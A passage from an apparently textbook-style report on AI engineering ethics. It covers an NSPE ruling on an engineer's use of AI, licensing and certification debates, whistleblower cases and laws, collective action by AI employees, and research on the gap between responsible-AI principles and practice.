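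The board considered whether each use of AI was ethical and whether Engineer A should have told the client about it. It judged the use of AI for the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary citations.

The plans were a more serious matter because Engineer A had sealed them without "responsible charge" of the work. NSPE defines this as active involvement from conception to completion, and reviewing finished drawings is not enough. Using the AI tool was not unethical in itself. The board compared it to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the suggestions and understand the result before accepting it.

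The board ruled that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. This is hard to reconcile with the board's own statement that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure. In its reasoning on privacy, the board treated uploading data to open-source AI software as putting it in the public domain, but such software can run on an engineer's own computer without sending the data anywhere. An engineer should therefore find out where a tool stores its data, whatever its licence.

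The ruling on responsible charge matters most for AI. If an AI model writes the shuttle's braking code and an engineer only reads it afterwards, the engineer has not met NSPE's definition, even if the code is correct.

### Why most AI engineers have no licence

A US engineering licence normally requires an accredited degree, about four years of experience, and passes in two exams, one on engineering fundamentals and one on a particular field. Licensed engineers who sign and seal a bridge design take personal responsibility for it. An official can reject plans that have no seal.

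Most states exempt engineers from licensing if they work for a manufacturer on its own products. As a result, people who design cars, aircraft or software usually don't need a licence, while someone who designs a small public footbridge needs one.

The United States tried to license software engineers. Texas began in 1998, and a national exam developed by NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas licensing board followed in 2013, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the council that runs the licensing exams, reports that only 81 people took the software exam in its first five years. In 2018, 19 registered. The council reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it ended this one after the April 2019 sitting.

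IEEE-USA attributes part of the problem to the exam on engineering fundamentals, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. It recommends the computer engineering exam to those who still want a licence. A simpler explanation is that few employers asked for a licence. Alberta, in Canada, has since moved further from licensing. In 2023 a court refused to stop technology workers from calling themselves software engineers, and the province then changed its law to allow the title.

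### Should AI engineers need one?

NSPE (2023) argues that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. A licence would set a minimum level of competence and give the public someone to hold responsible. It could also help an engineer refuse to approve a system. If the shuttle's safety case needed a licensed engineer's signature, a company that dismissed one engineer for refusing to sign would have to find another willing to risk their licence.

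ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it judged the field's knowledge too immature for a licence to give the public much assurance. This objection is even stronger for AI, because examiners need settled answers and experts still disagree about how to specify a learned component or what makes a frontier model's safeguards sufficient. There is also little evidence that licensing would help. A 2015 US government review of licensed occupations found that licensing often raised prices, and that most studies did not find improvements in quality or safety.

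Another objection is that hundreds of people may work on one model, so no single engineer can take responsible charge of it. NSPE's code partly addresses this by letting one engineer coordinate a project while specialists sign the parts they prepared. This works for a shuttle's brakes and sensors, but it is much less convincing for a general-purpose model, because the people who choose the training data can't predict every ability that results.

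The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, argues that firms must manage their organisational capability as well as the technology. Engineer A's case supports this, because a firm that had replaced the retired mentor might have caught the errors. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values and ideological views differ significantly from the public's. This is a reason not to let the profession write its own licensing rules, but it doesn't count against a licence that elected lawmakers control.

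The strongest argument is for a narrow licence, required only of those who sign safety cases for products such as driverless shuttles. A licence for everyone who trains a model would affect many people whose work endangers nobody.

### Certificates for auditors and governance staff

Professional bodies have created voluntary certificates for people who check or manage AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals introduced its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate in 2024. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on AI, the laws that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. ISACA, an association for information technology auditors, followed in 2025 with certificates in AI audit and AI security management. Candidates for these must already hold a recognised qualification, so the audit certificate builds on experience of checking other systems.

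None of these certificates gives its holder an exclusive right to do the work. ISACA can withdraw a certificate from someone who violates its code, but that person can still audit AI for any client willing to hire them. An employer can reasonably treat a certificate as evidence that someone knows the main rules, but it is much weaker evidence that they can find a flaw in a test of a hiring tool, or would report one to a manager who doesn't want to hear about it.

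### The experiment on ACM's code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a code of ethics affects decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that ACM's code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

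Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most of the scenarios came from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online, about subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics (43%) were willing to build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%). The margin of error on that gap is about ±19 points, so the code could have lowered the share by as much as 13 points without the experiment detecting it.

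The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the result shows little about whether a code is better than no mention of ethics at all. The participants said what they would do in an imaginary job, where refusing had no consequences for them. They had read the code only once, which is different from working for years among people who take it seriously.

The experiment adapted a 1998 study of business students, which also found no effect. But several other experiments outside computing found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. Nobody appears to have repeated the software experiment. It is a good reason not to expect much from giving someone a code, but only weak evidence that codes never matter.

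More hopefully, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would build the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 did. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the scandal changed their minds. Still, teaching engineers about real cases is cheap and seems worth testing.

### What happened to engineers who raised concerns

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected 115 survey responses from software engineers about concerns they had had at work, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Because people with concerns chose to take part, the study can't show how common such concerns are among engineers generally, but it gives detailed accounts of what engineers tried to do about them.

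Engineers' success in raising concerns depended heavily on how much of the business they were questioning. One engineer reported a possible error in a simulation of construction cranes, and the company investigated and corrected it. Another objected to a payday lender's business model but concluded that raising the objection was pointless because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company. Savings and family support made it easier to act, while a work visa made it harder.

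IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a larger survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Even so, 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that monitors citizens. Some may have thought the restriction justified, so the figure doesn't measure how many would act against their conscience.

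### From a written note to a report outside

An engineer with a safety concern should first write it down, with the date, the test result, the software version and the manager's decision. A record rarely prevents harm by itself. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a faulty seal could destroy a space shuttle. They let Challenger launch six months later, and seven people died, but the memo helped investigators establish what the company had known. Taking company files home can breach a contract or the law, so an engineer should get legal advice before copying them.

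The next step is to raise the concern with someone who can act on it, and to propose a remedy. The engineers in Widder's study often did best when the remedy also suited the company. One persuaded managers to drop a facial identification system for a simpler one that compared two photographs, partly by arguing that the team was too small for the original plan. Another warned that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client dismissed the concern, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire him.

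An older opinion from NSPE's ethics board also supports trying internal routes first. The board criticised an engineer for choosing an adversarial route before trying gentler ones when the public was in no direct danger. The shuttle engineer has less reason to wait, because passengers and pedestrians could be hurt.

If the company doesn't act, the engineer can refuse to do the work. A programmer of hospital software told a manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not risk patients' lives on a rushed update. Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. One client cancelled a project after an engineer resigned, but another company hired a replacement. Moving to other work is easier on the engineer, although the project usually continues.

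Reporting to a regulator can succeed where internal complaints fail. McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers at Volkswagen objected to the emissions software but did not go to the authorities. The cheating came to light only after outside researchers tested the cars on the road, and a US court later imprisoned an engineer who had helped build the software. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told the US road safety regulator about engine defects in 2016. Hyundai later fired him, but the company and its affiliate Kia agreed in 2020 to pay $81 million in penalties, and the regulator awarded Kim over $24 million.

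Going public is the riskiest step for an individual, but it can change a company quickly. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within days, the company said it would not take anyone's shares and began releasing former employees from the agreements.

### Legal protection in the United States and the EU

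In the US, whistleblower protection depends on what is reported. Federal law protects employees of vehicle and parts makers who report safety defects, and would probably cover the shuttle engineer. No equivalent law covers AI in general. Senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill that gap, but it does not appear to have become law.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects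 reports of illegal conduct but not of every danger.

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants who report violations of EU law in listed areas, including product safety and data protection. They can go to an authority without telling the company first. If the company then penalises them, it has to prove that it had another valid reason. The directive also protects people who go public if an authority has failed to act within three months (six in some cases) or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

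Since August 2026 the directive has also covered violations of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office already had an online channel for anonymous reports. However, the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an engineer who finds that a hiring tool is biased may have to rely on data protection or discrimination law. Legal protection also does little against informal punishment. One person Widder interviewed said a director had told him that his career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

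### Acting together

A company can replace one engineer much more easily than a whole team. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and let its contract expire the following year. The programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. US labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, but whether it protects protests about a product's effects on other people is much less clear.

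The largest recent example is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Because they addressed the government, they avoided the objection that a company slowing down alone would only fall behind.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the proposal as "regulatory capture". The letter may have made it easier for the executives to speak, but the timing alone isn't enough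 to tell, and they could have had other reasons.

Signing the letter was also a much smaller commitment than refusing to work. If 1,100 engineers said they would not train the next model without outside testing, their employers would have to respond even if the government did nothing. But the engineers would be risking their jobs, and those on work visas might have to leave the country.

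## Checking whether principles change engineering practice

Most large AI developers have published ethical principles, but these protect the public only if they change what engineers build. Researchers use the term "principle-to-practice gap" for the difference between an organisation's stated principles and what its engineers do. They can't observe what a company would have built without its principles, so they have mostly asked practitioners about their work. A few have watched engineers in meetings, and very few have run experiments.

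### Four things that medicine has

In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt counted at least 84 initiatives that had published AI principles, and noted that the principles closely resembled those of medical ethics. He argued that medicine can put its principles into practice because it has shared aims, professional norms, proven methods and accountability, all of which AI development lacked.

Aims have changed least. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. The maker of a hiring tool, by contrast, works for employers, and a rejected applicant isn't its customer. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. In more than 120 of them, companies often gave ethics and safety work less priority than other AI development.

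Professional codes set out norms for AI developers, but most developers have never agreed to follow them. A doctor with a difficult case can consult colleagues or a hospital ethics committee. *Excuses, Excuses*, which draws on earlier studies of developers, concludes that they feel responsible for more than their job description but lack a strong community that could examine their choices. Companies have created specialist jobs in AI ethics, but the non-profit All Tech Is Human argues in *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* that the way the technology industry organises jobs keeps people who understand both technical systems and democratic values from having real authority over decisions.

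Engineers have far more methods than they did in 2019, including IEEE 7000 and the adapted forms of hazard analysis. Few have been proven the way medical treatments are, since only two of the 161 studies in the review used controlled experiments.

Accountability has changed most. Authorities in the EU and California can now fine companies under laws written for AI, although individual engineers still have no licence that can be revoked. But a law can have little visible effect. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, but it does mean that applicants have no audit results to read.

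### What the early interviews found

A team led by Jessica Morley at Oxford conducted one of the first studies to ask practitioners about these problems. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports that the study found practitioners had a limited understanding of principles such as fairness and accountability.

A Stanford study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), combined 25 interviews with observation of industry workshops and training. It described "decoupling", in which a company's daily work diverges from its public policy. Ethics staff struggled because product launches came first, because the company measured success in numbers that ethics work couldn't supply, and because frequent reorganisations broke up their working relationships. People who raised concerns often did so at personal risk.

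*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) asked 26 US practitioners whether ethics work changed products. Ethics staff had little authority over product teams, so they persuaded those teams by presenting ethical concerns as legal risks or quality defects. This could work for a problem such as an error rate that differed between groups, but it helped much less when someone thought the company shouldn't build the product at all.

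Deng and colleagues compared earlier and later studies to see what has changed since. They found two studies from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Before 2022, teams often tested for fairness only after a public scandal or when one colleague insisted. Since 2023, more practitioners have described established procedures, software toolkits in regular use, and specialists whose job is to run the tests. Some employers now include documentation in performance targets.

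Most of these comparisons involve different people at different companies. One exception is a study by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had started to treat AI ethics as an important issue. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of a change in attitudes, but it still relies on what they said. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they are partly assessing their own field.

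### What recent studies add

Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. They recruited two-thirds through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through online forums. They removed 24 sets of answers that appeared to come from an AI model.

Among the 307 people with experience of developing AI, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy, the best-known principle. About 68% said they always or often considered ethics principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did. Product managers and executives were the most familiar with the principles. Testers and security specialists reported paying attention mainly to privacy. This is worrying for companies that rely on testers to catch unfairness, but the survey included only 20 testers with AI development experience. Familiarity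 varied more among people in the same role than between roles, so job title is a poor predictor of how well someone knows the principles.

People who said they were more familiar with the principles also reported using them more often. On a five-point scale, each extra point of familiarity was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in frequency of use, while years of experience made no clear difference. The association is modest, and because both ratings are self-reported, someone who wants to appear conscientious may give high answers to both questions.

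For *Bridging the gap* (2025), Harrison, Ajjan and colleagues interviewed managers and executives, who discussed ethical principles but had not put them into practice as widely as the researchers expected. The researchers then surveyed developers and found that their attitudes to technology, confidence in their own ability and sense of what others expected were all related to whether they developed AI ethically. Harrison and colleagues advise managers to translate principles into rules for developers. This is sensible, though a survey can't establish that confidence leads to ethical work, because doing the work may also build confidence.

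An engineering education project at Virginia Tech is studying how engineers reason about particular decisions. *Exploring How AI Engineers Perceive and Develop Translational Ethical Competency* (Ali, Zhu and Kim, 2026) reports on the project's first 12 interviews. Each engineer receives a case about a self-driving vehicle in advance, discusses how to apply five ethical principles to it, and then reconstructs a design decision from their own work. At the end, the interviewer repeats the reasoning back so the engineer can correct it. This method should produce more reliable accounts than asking people whether they care about fairness.

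In the interviews so far, several engineers have explained ethical questions by referring to their company's policies and internal review procedures. If later interviews confirm this, the wording of those policies matters a great deal. An engineer who looks up "fairness" and finds only a promise to respect everyone still won't know which error rate to compare.

At the University of Manchester, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. Every participant was aware of ethical problems, but they often couldn't act on them. One thought that all the concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised". The researchers identify five reasons:

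- Engineers work on one layer of a system and are far from the people it affects.
- Companies hand ethics over to tools and checklists.
- Managers reward speed more than careful work.
- Commercial pressure wears down engineers' motivation over time.
- Engineers have to make ethical judgments for which they have no training.

The interviews support the conclusion that ethics training is not enough by itself. Vlasceanu and colleagues go further and conclude that more training won't solve the problem, although lack of training is one of the five reasons they give. An engineer needs to know that a hiring tool's error rates differ between groups, and also needs someone with authority to listen. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) announces a larger survey of engineers to test the findings.

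### Which causes have good support

Many of these studies name the same obstacles, but the amount of evidence behind each one varies a lot.

| Cause | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Launch pressure | The schedule leaves time for only a superficial bias test | Very broad: more than 120 studies in the review report low priority for this work, as do the Stanford and Manchester interviews |
| Lack of knowledge | An engineer deletes the column for sex and assumes the bias has gone | More than 120 studies in the review |
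| Vague principles | Company policy doesn't correspond to any step in the engineer's work | More than 100 studies in the review, including a survey of over 1,000 executives |
| Tools that don't fit the work | A toolkit checks a model's answers but not how people labelled its data | Many of the same studies |
| Unclear responsibility | One company builds the model, another builds the product, and neither can examine the whole system | Several interview studies |
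| Lack of authority | Ethics staff can advise a product team but not stop a release | Several interview studies, including *Minimum Viable Ethics* and Manchester's |
| Missing measures | Good ethics work doesn't appear in the numbers on which managers judge a team | Mainly the Stanford study; a few others report that teams can't define a fair output from generative AI |

These counts measure how often a problem comes up, not how much damage it does. People may find it easier to blame a deadline than their own lack of interest. Many of the studies also interviewed similar people in the United States and Britain, so the 120 papers are not fully independent evidence. To rank the causes properly, a researcher would have to remove one, for example by giving half the teams an extra week for testing, and compare the teams' products.

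Some causes also reinforce each other. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding any of them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. More time would not have helped those teams much, but if a company only added training, its staff might understand the measures and have no time to use them.

### What people say and what they do

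Surveys and interviews depend on people describing their own conduct accurately. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, could compare such descriptions with what engineers did, because they spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that wanted its staff to adopt responsible AI practices. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached people through them.

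Ethics came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the researchers attended. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a design template and filled in the parts that helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When asked directly about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately replied that the project had none.

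This is one organisation, so it doesn't disprove the 68% in the survey, but it is hard to reconcile with the Manchester finding that every engineer was aware of the problems. The difference may come from who takes part, because people who agree to an interview about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, while a project meeting includes whoever is working on the project.

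People can also mean different things by "familiar." European participants in Baldwin and colleagues' survey said they were less familiar with every principle except privacy than participants elsewhere did, whereas the review found consistently higher awareness among Europeans. People who have to deal with detailed laws may be slower to call themselves familiar with the subject. But the samples also differ, so we can't tell from these surveys whether that explains the conflicting results.

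The participants also come from a narrow part of the industry. Only 9 of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia, and most examined older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and stakes may create different problems.

The most serious limitation is that these studies don't measure harm. A researcher can learn that a team held four ethics workshops without finding out whether its hiring tool rejected fewer suitable people. The studies also often leave out the people affected. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) drew on interviews with professionals in a small field that deals with exploitation, and deliberately excluded survivors. This was a reasonable way to protect them, but professionals can't report harms they never learned about.

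### Following one principle through a company

A better check is to pick one principle and look for its effects in a company's records. In a hypothetical case, an auditor visits a company that makes a hiring tool and has promised on its website to treat all applicants fairly.

| Record | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The share of suitable applicants selected may differ by at most 5 percentage points between two groups. The entry is dated January, before any test. |
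| Test | In March, testers tried version 3.4 on 1,000 suitable applicants from each group. The gap was 7.2 points. |
| Release decision | Two days later, the head of products approved version 3.4. The minutes read "bias test complete" and don't mention the result. |
| Incident record | Since April, 31 applicants have complained about unexplained rejections. Support staff filed these under "account questions", and nobody responsible for fairness has read them. |

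The principle led to a clear requirement and a sound test, so an auditor who checked only those would have reported a success. But the failed test didn't affect the release decision, because the person who approved the release either didn't know the result or didn't have to respond to it. The company could fix this with little effort by requiring the minutes to include the measured gap and the name of whoever accepted it.

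The complaints reveal a second break, since even a serious problem in use couldn't lead the company to revise its requirement. The auditor should therefore also work backwards from a few complaints. For example, a blind applicant might have complained that their screen-reading software couldn't handle the test. If no requirement mentions disability, an auditor who started from the list of requirements would miss this problem.

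The auditor needs the original files with their editing history to confirm that the requirement came before the test. It also helps to interview the tester and the head of products separately about what happened to the 7.2 points.

One release could be an exception, so the auditor should look at a whole year of releases. Suppose the company made 20 releases and 5 failed the fairness test. If all 5 went out on schedule, the test had no visible effect. If the company held back 4 of them until a new version passed, while releases that passed the first time were rarely late, the principle probably affected the product. OpenAI's handling of Astra would do fairly well on this check, because a test result led the company to pause some of the work.

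A company could also have no failed tests because its engineers corrected problems early. The auditor should then ask for an example of a design the team rejected or a dataset it replaced for fairness reasons. If nobody can name one, the lack of failures more likely means the limit was too easy to meet.

This kind of audit needs access that few companies give to outsiders, and a thorough one would take days for a single principle. It also can't prove that the principle caused a change, because fear of a lawsuit could have led to the same decision. Still, it would show whether people follow the safeguards in practice, which is the question Vlasceanu and colleagues want regulators to ask.

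### Interventions that researchers have tested

In the experiment on ACM's code of ethics, showing people the code a single time had no measurable effect. Nahar and colleagues had more success with stories. Their tool uses an AI model to write short, concrete stories about how the user's own system could cause severe and surprising harm. In one example, software that schedules lift maintenance keeps postponing repairs to a lift because only one person, a disabled employee, uses it.

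They tested the tool on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in AI ethics. To attract such people, they advertised a study about evaluating machine learning and hardly mentioned ethics. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project twice, first without stories and then with either the new stories or plainer ones from the same AI model.

| Second task | Plain stories | Surprising stories |
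|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms identified | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The difference in time has a margin of error of about 4 minutes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. According to the paper's introduction, people spent ten times longer, but these averages show that they spent twice as long. The experiment measured attention during a session of about an hour, with a researcher present, so it can't show that anyone built a safer product. Choosing stories for their severity may also draw attention to dramatic harms that rarely happen, so a team would still need a hazard analysis to decide which harms to deal with first.

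Another tool, Farsight, shows people possible harms while they write instructions for an AI model. Zijie Wang and colleagues designed it with 10 practitioners and tried it with 42, who became better at identifying harms without help. Deng and colleagues found 19 studies that proposed tools for a particular stage or use of AI, several of which were also designed with practitioners. Practitioners generally liked these tools, so they are more likely to use them, but this doesn't show that the tools reduce harm.

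The best evidence that products changed comes from audits by outside researchers. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. For women with darker skin, Microsoft's software was wrong 21% of the time, and IBM's and Face++'s 35%. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rates for these women had fallen to 2% for Microsoft, 17% for IBM and 4% for Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% in the second test.

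The comparison is not a randomised trial, and companies that knew how the researchers would test them could have improved more on that kind of photograph than in general. The audit also didn't address whether anyone should use such software. But it measured the products themselves, and the companies improved them within months of public criticism, though all three could probably have found the problem earlier.

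No published trial appears to have tested whether an ethics review board, a chief ethics officer, staff training or a set of principles makes a company's AI products less harmful. Such a trial would be possible. Researchers have randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories in Gujarat, and a large company could introduce a new review in half of its product teams a year before the others. If the review cut the share of releases that exceed the company's limit for unfairness from 30% to 10%, researchers would need about 62 releases in each half, from separate products, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
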